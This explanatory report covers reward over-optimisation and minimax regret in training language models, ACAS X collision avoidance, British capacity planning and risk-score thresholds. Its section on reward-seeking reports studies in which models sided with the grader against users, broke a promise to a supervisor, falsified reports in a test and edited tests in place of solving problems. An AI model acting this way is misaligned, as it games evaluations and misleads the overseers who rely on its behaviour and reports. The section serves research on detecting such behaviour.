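A second version makes the set smaller by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Designers can then see which weights would hurt a policy most. Under the worst weights on the proxy's features, this version beat the reference policy by 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues instead used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy had left out, it fell short of the reference policy by 0.12 and 0.17.

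### Why minimising regret can be less cautious

Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to the reward model instead. Suppose a language model can give two answers to a prompt. Their proxy scores are 4 and 3, and the true scores may differ from these by a total of δ = 2. The policy gives the first answer with probability π.

Under maximin, the worst case lowers the score of whichever answer the policy gives more often. If the policy gives the first answer with probability π ≥ ½, its guaranteed score is 4π + 3(1 − π) − 2π = 3 − π, which is highest at π = ½. The best policy therefore gives each answer with equal probability, even though the reward model scores the first answer higher.

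Regret is the gap between the best answer's score and the policy's expected score, both measured with the same true scores. If the second answer is really worth 5, always giving the first has a regret of 1. If the first is really worth 6, choosing by coin toss has a regret of 1.5. Giving the first answer with probability π = ¾ minimizes the largest regret, which is then 0.75 in both cases.

| Possible error δ | Probability of the first answer, maximin | Probability of the first answer, minimax regret |
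|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% |

With more answers, let *r̂ᵢ* be the proxy score of answer *i* and π*ᵢ* its probability. If answer *i* turns out to be the best, the most damaging error raises its score by the full δ. The policy shares in that rise only when it gives answer *i*, so its regret grows by δ(1 − π*ᵢ*). The largest regret is therefore:

max over *i* of [*r̂ᵢ* + δ(1 − π*ᵢ*)] − Σ π*ⱼr̂ⱼ*

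Maximin instead maximises Σ π*ⱼr̂ⱼ* − δ × (the largest π*ᵢ*), where the penalty is the same whichever answer has the largest probability. Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks the answers in the same order as the proxy, the policy that minimises regret earns at least as much true reward as the maximin policy. That condition fails when the proxy ranks a bad answer above a good one, which is when over-optimisation does most harm. In the example, the coin toss does better if the second answer is the better one.

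A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm adds a bonus to the scores in GRPO:

1. Sample a group of *G* answers and score them with the reward model.
2. Divide each answer's probability under the current model by the group's total, to get *qᵢ*.
3. Set δ to a starting value plus a multiple of the model's divergence from the original, so that δ grows as the model drifts.
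4. Calculate *uᵢ* = exp((*r̂ᵢ* − δ*qᵢ*)/τ) / *qᵢ*, where τ controls how sharply the bonus favours a few answers.
5. Add δ*G* × *qᵢuᵢ* / Σ*uⱼ* to each answer's score, then continue with GRPO.

The bonus is largest for high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives, which discourages the model from settling on one answer too early.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. They ran each method five times and recorded the highest gold reward it reached, measured as the gain over the untrained starting point.

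| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Two other methods, one that discourages unfamiliar answers and one that changes how the reward model learns, reached 0.96 and 0.87. The full regret method beat GRPO by 13%, and maximin did worse than no protection. Both results fit the theory, but the simpler regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one answer, also did worse than GRPO. Minimising regret therefore helped only when combined with the smoother bonus and the growing δ. Maximin might have done better with a smaller δ, since in the two-answer example it ignores the proxy's ranking only when δ exceeds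 the gap between the scores.

Wang and colleagues used the gold model to set the starting value of δ and tune other settings, as well as to measure the results. A developer would also need it to know when to stop training, because every method can deteriorate if training goes on too long. The gold model was a larger version of the same type of network as the proxy, so the two may make some of the same errors. A comparison by human raters, on a much larger language model, would be stronger evidence.

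### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can also learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards, and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

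To distinguish seeking reward from doing what users want, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style, and the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking to that extent. The documents described users' preferences as well as the grader's because a model that read only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

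The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

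Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it could complete its task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues recorded how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

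The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it less honest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. A developer who saw only the 9% rate might conclude that the model was honest, when its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. Results were similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

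Rewarding models for cheating made them shift further towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In one coding evaluation, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

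Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Internal signs of unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader reduced the reward the model earned.

The o3 result comes from a single training run and may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed too much from o3's to produce reward-seeking, or the measurement may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

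### Whether more varied training helps

The usual advice for an imperfect proxy is to train in more varied environments. In one well-known experiment, a game-playing agent learned to run right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always on the right. Designers can fix this by moving the coin during training, so that running right no longer earns the reward.

The same fix may not prevent reward-seeking. An agent that correctly works out what the grader rewards will earn a high reward wherever the coin is, so training does not favour an agent that does what the designers intend over one that seeks reward. *Physics of RL* proposes the hypothesis that varied training even makes reward-seeking more likely. This is based on a toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

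A simplified calculation shows how training in more environments can favor reward-seeking. Suppose each round of practice doubles the weight of a successful strategy, and there is time for 20 rounds. Reward-seeking works in every environment, while each skill works in only one but starts with 1,000 times the weight. With one environment, both double 20 times, so the skill keeps its 1,000-fold lead. With two environments and the rounds split evenly, each skill doubles only 10 times, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times. Reward-seeking therefore grows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much as each skill and ends with slightly more weight.

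The calculation applies equally to useful general abilities, such as arithmetic or careful reading, which is one reason developers want variety. It also leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. The o3 experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, which may make such tests easier.

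Training on several objectives has the same weakness. Robust methods choose a policy that does well under many reward functions, but a model that can identify which one the grader is using could do well under all of them. Varied training still helps against narrow mistakes such as running to the right. The results from Redwood's models suggest that developers should also remove graders that reward cheating. To find out whether a model is seeking reward, developers need tests in which the grader rewards something they don't want. They should keep those tests out of training, because a model trained on them may have learned only what those tests reward.

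## What the records of two deployed planning methods show

Researchers running a training experiment can change the reward and train again. An organisation that deploys a planning method can rarely start again, but its documents record the objective it chose, the changes it made and sometimes the results. These records can't show how a different objective would have performed in service, because nobody used one. Two deployed methods have unusually detailed records. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X maximises expected reward under a single probabilistic model, while British electricity planners use minimax regret and assign no probabilities to their scenarios.

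### From rules to a reward function

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry a collision avoidance system, and for decades that system has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its traffic advisories warn pilots that another aircraft, the intruder, may become a threat. Its resolution advisories tell them to climb, descend, level off or limit their vertical speed.

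TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and assumes that pilots respond after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a pilot obeyed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told the crew to climb. The aircraft hit a second aircraft that was descending on TCAS's advice, and 71 people died, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Kochenderfer (2015) points out in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second aircraft's advisory.

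Engineers later changed the rules to cover such cases. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) note that this version of TCAS contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. They also report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur in normal operations. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers write a model and a reward function, and a computer works out the advice.

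### The model of pilots and intruders

Kochenderfer describes an early prototype for large aircraft. It treats an encounter as an MDP with one-second steps, but the system can't observe the state exactly. The state has six variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time to a potential collision, the current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it.

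A pilot who receives a first advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 in each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. The chance that the pilot has not responded is 40% after five seconds, since (5/6)⁵ = 0.40, and 16% after ten. The system therefore plans for slow pilots as well as typical ones. When an advisory becomes stronger or weaker, the average delay is three seconds.

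In the model, the intruding aircraft speeds up or slows its climb or descent at random. The designers also tried modeling the intruder's own collision avoidance system, but this brought little benefit. They preferred simple models because these are easier to check and less likely to fit the peculiarities of one airspace too closely.

### The reward table

The reward function adds up the entries for all events that apply in a given second. These are some of the prototype's 20 entries:

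| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The aircraft meet with 175 ft or less between their altitudes | −1 |
| The system orders a change of vertical speed although the aircraft are over 650 ft apart in altitude and closing at under 2,000 ft a minute | −0.1 |
| It reverses an advisory, for example from climb to descend | −0.008 |
| It strengthens an advisory | −0.005 |
| It weakens an advisory | −0.001 |
| It gives no advisory | +0.000000001 |

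If we ignore the other entries, a reversal is worthwhile only when it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than 0.8 percentage points. The designers needed such penalties because, as the FAA adviser Michael Castle remarks in *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014), a perfectly safe system could just alert pilots all the time.

The table is a proxy objective. Safety analysts count a near collision when two aircraft come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally, but the reward function penalises vertical separations of up to 175 ft, which builds in a margin. The earliest reward functions penalised only near collisions, first advisories, strengthening and reversals. The designers added the other entries after simulations produced advice that pilots would have found unsuitable.

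### Computing the advice

The designers solve the Bellman equation for this model by dynamic programming, which gives a value Q(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every state *s*. A state with *k* seconds left can lead only to states with *k* − 1 seconds left, so the computer starts at zero seconds and works back to 40 in a single pass. The grid has more than 26 million points, but the calculation takes a few minutes on a workstation. Aircraft carry these values as a lookup table.

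In flight, altimeters have errors, and the intruder transmits its altitude rounded to 25 or 100 ft. The system therefore keeps a set of possible states *sᵢ* with weights *wᵢ* and picks the action *a* with the highest Σ *wᵢ* × Q(*sᵢ*, *a*). In an invented example, the intruder is above with probability 0.6 and below with probability 0.4. Descending is worth −0.01 if the intruder is above and −0.40 if it is below, climbing is worth −0.30 and −0.01, and levelling off is worth −0.05 in both cases. The weighted averages are −0.166, −0.184 and −0.05, so the system advises the pilots to level off.

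The table leaves out some considerations, such as height above the ground, so the system adds costs for them during the flight. Near the ground, for instance, an infinite cost rules out certain advisories so that they don't disrupt landings.

### Three thresholds for traffic alerts

Traffic advisories should come about 10 to 15 seconds before a resolution advisory, so that pilots can look for the intruder and prepare. ACAS X derives them from the same table, using the expected cost of staying silent. With a single threshold, the alert would flicker on and off whenever the cost hovered near it, so the designers use three:

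- The on threshold is a fixed cost that silence must exceed before an alert can start.
- The squeeze threshold also requires the cheapest advisory to cost no more than silence plus a fixed margin, which prevents alerts that are too early or unnecessary.
- The off threshold ends the alert when the cost of silence falls below it, but only after at least eight seconds.

Suppose the on threshold is 0.10 and the margin is 0.05. If silence has a cost of 0.12 and the lowest-cost advisory has a cost of 0.20, nothing happens, because the gap of 0.08 exceeds the margin. When the costs reach 0.15 and 0.18, the gap is only 0.03 and the traffic alert sounds. When silence has a higher cost than the advisory, the system issues the advisory. The designers chose the real thresholds by running simulations on radar data, balancing alerts that lead to nothing against advisories that surprise pilots.

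### The tuning loop

To tune the system, the designers needed a way to compare reward functions. They simulated each candidate in millions of encounters and measured near collisions, alerts, reversals and other results. An ad hoc committee of experts agreed on weights that combined these measures into one score. The search then went as follows:

1. Vary each design parameter on its own and drop those that barely affect the results.
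2. Compute and simulate lookup tables for a sample of settings.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings.
4. Simulate the setting with the largest expected improvement, update the statistical model and repeat.

Evaluating one setting took an hour on a cluster of 64 computers. By 2014 a cycle took about 20 minutes, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014). Analysts reviewed the best candidates each week and revised the objective to reflect their preferences. The search could optimise the reward table for the committee's score, but it couldn't determine how many extra alerts a small gain in safety was worth.

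Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, but the first had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, its advisories changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The designers raised the penalty for reversals and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. The first three versions also issued more disruptive climb and descend orders than TCAS, so the designers added a penalty that grows with the change in vertical speed an advisory requires.

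The early versions behaved as their reward function specified. People discovered what the function lacked by comparing the results with TCAS and examining hundreds of encounters by hand. This is good evidence for reviewing behaviour as well as scores, although reviewers may have missed other faults.

### Test results

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues report risk ratios of 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS. The prototype in Kochenderfer's book has a risk ratio less than 40% of TCAS's and issues 30% fewer alerts and 22% fewer reversals.

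The safety figures come from a model of American airspace, which the designers fitted to 393,077 encounters from nine months of radar data. They measured alerts and reversals by replaying more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters. Holland and colleagues report 59% fewer alerts in their summary and 50% fewer in their discussion, while Castle reports 30% fewer for the version flight-tested in 2013. Castle's count includes military flights and approaches to parallel runways, which may explain part of the difference.

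The number of alerts also depended on what the designers tuned for. In Castle's figures, the flight-test version produced 70% as many alerts as TCAS. This rose to 85% in the first version tuned for altimeter errors, then fell in the next version to 67% with the existing sensors and 61% with satellite-based position data.

The first flight test took place at an FAA centre in New Jersey in August 2013. The prototype flew for more than 21 hours on 11 flights without a hardware or software failure, and it performed as desired in most of the 127 planned encounters. It also gave unwanted alerts when aircraft levelled off 500 ft apart or made normal parallel approaches, and it sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when it should have. Some results differed from the simulations, so the designers revised their analysis. A test like this can reveal practical faults, but 127 encounters are far too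 few to measure the risk of a rare collision.

### Approval and use

ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X that replaces TCAS on large aircraft. The FAA's equipment standard for it took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. Maggard (2023) of the FAA reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems* that no manufacturer had applied for certification under the new standard by September 2023. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS in November 2022. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes it as the only ACAS X variant shown to be equivalent to the current TCAS for European airspace. The EU has allowed it since March 2025.

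In April 2025, at least 25,000 aircraft carried TCAS II, and EUROCONTROL still did not know when the first aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe or when manufacturers would supply the equipment. A 2026 article from the International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS Xa as already in the field and replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics. The two accounts may be compatible, since the article came a year later and is not limited to Europe. But approval and installation do not show how well ACAS Xa performs in service, so the evidence that it is safer still comes mainly from simulations.

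### Independent simulations

Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre ran such simulations separately from the designers. The simulations, reported in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, used four sets of 50,000 encounters in which two aircraft would come dangerously close if neither reacted. Both aircraft carried the same system, either TCAS II or ACAS Xa. The simulated pilots varied in how quickly and strongly they responded, and some did not respond at all.

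Pilot behaviour affected the risk of a near collision much more than the choice of system did. When pilots responded in the standard way and sensors had no errors, ACAS Xa was considerably better than TCAS II in most encounters with turns or changes of vertical speed. But a late response could remove this advantage. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 450 ft apart when one pilot ignored ACAS Xa. When that pilot responded late, both aircraft changed direction at the wrong moment and nearly collided. An airline might gain more from training pilots to respond promptly than from replacing TCAS, though the simulations did not compare the two.

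Stroeve also questions how earlier studies handled altimeter errors. They simulated an encounter without errors and then added a random error to the final separation. In reality, a wrong altitude can change the advisory itself, and with it the whole encounter. Simulating the errors from the start raised the estimated probability of a near collision by the following amounts:

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
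|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simplified method. That is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the difference in encounters with turns, because ACAS Xa starts from a lower risk there and a small absolute increase is a large percentage of it. The concern is stronger for changes of vertical speed, where sensor errors also added more absolute risk for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Regulators can guard against over-tuning by testing a system with models that its designers did not use.

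ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises remote pilots how to keep well clear of other aircraft. In one simulation, two drones on converging paths followed this advice and kept forcing each other off course, so neither reached its destination. They stayed more than a kilometre apart, so the encounter would count as a success if near collisions were the only measure.

### The missing reward function

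The ACAS Xa standard defines 362 algorithms in 489 pages, but Stroeve notes that it omits the reward function and the model behind the lookup table. The standards body RTCA distributes the table separately. In the TCAS standard, by contrast, engineers can read every rule and parameter.

An outsider with the table can test what ACAS Xa does in any encounter. To recover the rewards, one could rearrange the Bellman equation:

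R(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − γ Σₛ′ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max over *b* of Q(*s′*, *b*)

This requires the transition probabilities, which the standard also omits. Kochenderfer's book gives both the rewards and the model, but for an early prototype that the designers later changed. Outsiders need the current reward function to check how many unnecessary alerts the designers would accept to prevent one near collision.

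### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

Britain's electricity system operator, now called NESO, recommends each year how much generating capacity the government should secure through auctions. Too little risks power cuts, and too much costs consumers money. The operator has used minimax regret, under the name least worst regret, to make this recommendation and to decide which transmission network reinforcements to start.

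Edward Anderson and Stan Zachary examine the 2015 recommendation in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. It covered the winter of 2019–20 and used five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a colder winter or less renewable power. For a capacity of *x* megawatts, the cost in scenario *i* was:

C*ᵢ*(*x*) = £17,000 × (expected MWh of unmet demand) + £49,000 × *x*

These two prices are part of the objective. At the best capacity for a scenario, one more megawatt would cost £49,000 and prevent £49,000 worth of unmet demand, which is 2.9 MWh at £17,000 per MWh. A megawatt prevents one MWh of unmet demand in each hour of shortage, so the planners accept about 2.9 hours of expected shortage in that winter.

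The rule recommended 47.8 gigawatts (GW). Anderson and Zachary found that two of the 19 scenarios, both variations, determined this figure. The planners could have changed or deleted the other 17 without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

### How two scenarios fix the answer

Unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity grows, at a rate λ. If *m* is the best capacity for a scenario, the regret from buying *x* instead is:

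£49,000 × [*x* − *m* + (exp(−λ(*x* − *m*)) − 1)/λ]

Regret grows at most in proportion to the excess when planners buy too much, but exponentially when they buy too little. The scenarios differ only in *m*, so the largest regret always comes from the lowest or the highest one. Setting those two regrets equal, with L and H for the lowest and highest values of *m*, gives:

*x* = (1/λ) × log[(exp(λH) − exp(λL)) / (λ(H − L))]

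With invented values of L = 44 GW, H = 50 GW and λ = 0.5 per GW, the rule recommends 47.7 GW. Changing one assumption at a time has these effects:

| Change | Recommended capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7 GW |
| Lowest scenario moves from 44 to 42 GW | 47.2 GW |
| Highest scenario moves from 50 to 52 GW | 49.2 GW |
| Price of unmet demand doubles | 49.1 GW |

At £49,000 per megawatt, moving the highest scenario by 2 GW adds about £73 million to the bill. Planners adopted the rule partly to avoid arguing about probabilities, but they still have to argue about which extreme scenarios to include. The choice of price matters nearly as much in this example, and it has to be made outside the decision rule.

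If planners choose *n* quantities that can vary continuously, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions. More scenarios can matter when the decisions are yes-or-no choices about projects. Anderson and Zachary construct an example with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the choice. The choice can also depend on whether projects are considered separately or together. Suppose there are two identical projects, and for each one, building it causes a regret of 3 in one scenario and leaving it out causes a regret of 4 in the other. The rule approves each project when it is considered alone, because 3 is less than 4. When the projects are considered together, the largest regret is 6 for building both, 8 for building neither and 4 for building one, so the rule picks only one.

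### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to group scenarios around a few core ones and require each extreme scenario to be no more likely than its core scenario. Planners then minimise the worst expected regret over all probabilities that meet this condition, so no extreme scenario can have a probability above one half. In the invented example, let the core scenarios be 46 and 48 GW and the extremes 44 and 50 GW. Moving the highest scenario to 52 GW now raises the recommendation by 1.3 GW instead of 1.5. The improvement is small because regret from shortages rises so steeply that an extreme scenario still has a large effect at a probability of one half. If an extreme scenario can be at most a tenth as likely as its core scenario, the increase falls to 0.7 GW, but someone has to justify that limit.

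Another remedy addresses menu dependence, which lets a firm influence the choice by proposing a project that will never win. Planners could compare each option with the median option in a scenario instead of the best one, because a single artificial proposal has less effect on the median. Even so, when the total cost is the sum of the separate projects' costs, leaving out a project that the rule would have rejected can still change which others it selects.

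### Current practice

Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis to the operator. In its 2017 report, the operator examined the choice of scenarios thoroughly and found that year's recommendation robust. In 2021 the government's expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

NESO continues to use least worst regret. In 2025 it began adding a risk premium to the result, which the Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported, and it did so again in 2026. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) explains that NESO now relies more on simulations of random risks and includes fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. The ad hoc premium keeps reliability in line with the previous year's recommendation. This fits Anderson and Zachary's criticism, since planners who changed the list of scenarios then had to adjust the answer by hand. The regret rule alone therefore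 no longer determines the recommendation.

The minister makes the final decision. In February 2026 the energy department, DESNZ (2026), set a target of 6.3 GW for the auction covering 2026–27, accepting NESO's advice to add 0.5 GW. It set a target of 39.4 GW for 2029–30 after considering NESO's recommended adjustments and "wider factors", and held back 1 GW for a later auction.

Even after the winter in question, planners will find it hard to judge whether they used the right rule. Because only a few hours of shortage are expected, a winter without power cuts could result from a good decision, overspending or luck. Planners could recalculate what past auctions would have bought if the rule had been to minimise the average cost across scenarios, and compare the bills. But they would still have to use a model to estimate the harm from any extra shortages, and the estimate would depend on the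 price they put on unmet demand.

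## What audits of deployed risk scores show about targets and thresholds

The designers of ACAS X wrote down a penalty for each kind of error and revised the penalties after seeing the results. Organisations that use risk scores often skip this step. A hospital, welfare office or child protection agency scores each person and acts on the high scores, so its objective depends on two choices. The first is the target, the outcome that the score predicts, which is a proxy objective for what the organisation cares about. The second is the threshold above which the organisation acts, which determines how it trades false alarms against missed cases.

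Researchers audit deployed risk scores by comparing them with what later happened to the people scored. They can measure whom a system flags and how often it is right, but not how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

Suppose a person has a disease with probability *p*. Treating someone who doesn't have it is a false alarm, which costs C_FP more than leaving that person alone. Failing to treat someone who has it is a miss, which costs C_FN more than treating that person. The expected cost of treating is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not treating is *p* × C_FN. Treating is better when:

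*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the summed costs gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Conversely, an organisation that acts at a threshold *t* treats a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

| Threshold | How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm |
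|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |

The 1% limit for maintenance crews at the Maeslant Barrier implies that a miss, which endangers a crew, is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which stops work needlessly. Few people could defend that exact ratio, but they may not need to. In the test on old forecasts, raising the limit to 50% avoided 1,505 false alarms and added 286 misses. The 1% limit is therefore better than the 50% limit if a miss is more than about 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm, so experts who put the ratio at 10 and experts who put it at 100 can agree to choose 1% over 50%.

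The formula requires calibrated probabilities. For example, a quarter of the people with a score of 25% must have the disease. It also gives everyone with the same score the same treatment, whereas Manski would sometimes divide them between treatments when the probabilities are unknown.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose 2% of 10,000 people have a disease. A test is positive for 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

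| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alarm | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 alarms, 160 (14%) are correct. If 10% of people had the disease, 47% of the same test's alarms would be correct, and if 0.5% had it, 4% would be. So a developer who reports only sensitivity and specificity hasn't told a hospital what share of its alarms will be false.

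A threshold can be right even when few of its alarms are correct. Here, the test avoids 160 misses and raises 980 false alarms, so it is better than no test if a miss is more than 6.1 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept if an alarm leads to a blood test, but much harder if it sends a fraud investigator to someone's home.

### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought we should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In 2000 Heather Douglas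 added that values also matter earlier, such as when a pathologist has to classify a borderline tissue sample.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and a scientist who doesn't know which can't choose one level of confidence that suits both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about it.

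Jeffrey's division of labour suits some automated systems. A developer can supply calibrated probabilities, and a hospital can choose its threshold and publish the reasons. But this only works if someone makes a decision after seeing the probability. An alarm that checks every patient every 15 minutes either sounds or stays silent, so someone must set its threshold in advance. Showing staff the score instead lets them apply thresholds of their own, as when child welfare caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, a pattern described by Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

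The reply also does not address the choice of target. Analysts have to choose which outcome to predict before they can report its probability, and Douglas's point applies to that choice even if someone else sets the threshold.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex illnesses for extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

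The manufacturer had built the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to less trust between Black patients and doctors. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, the hospital's threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that gave equally sick patients the same priority, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

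The manufacturer had reasons for its choice. The programme aimed partly to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and the rest of the industry also predicted costs. To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms in the same way on different targets and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
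|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own target, and none did badly on the others. A manufacturer that checked only accuracy would have had little reason to notice that one choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Moving a single threshold would not have solved the problem, because the ranking put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

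The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. This is good evidence that changing a target can reduce bias, but the test used existing records. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version, but a hospital buying such a score in 2026 should still ask what the score predicts.

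### When staff capacity sets the threshold

The hospital's threshold was a percentile, which fixes how many patients qualify but not how ill they must be. Organisations with limited staff often choose thresholds this way. In an invented example, a programme has 300 places for 10,000 patients and takes those with the highest risk of a health crisis. In an ordinary year, the last patient admitted has a risk of 40%, which implies that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. After a hard winter, that patient's risk is 60%, and the implied ratio falls to 0.67, less than half its earlier value, although nobody decided to give missed patients less weight.

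Because the programme has only 300 places, filling them with the patients at highest risk is reasonable, provided those patients benefit most. But whoever set the budget then also set the threshold, perhaps without knowing it. Each year, managers can calculate the ratio this threshold implies and ask whether they would defend it in public. If they wouldn't, they have an argument for adding places after a hard winter or leaving some empty in a healthy year.

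### The Epic sepsis alarm

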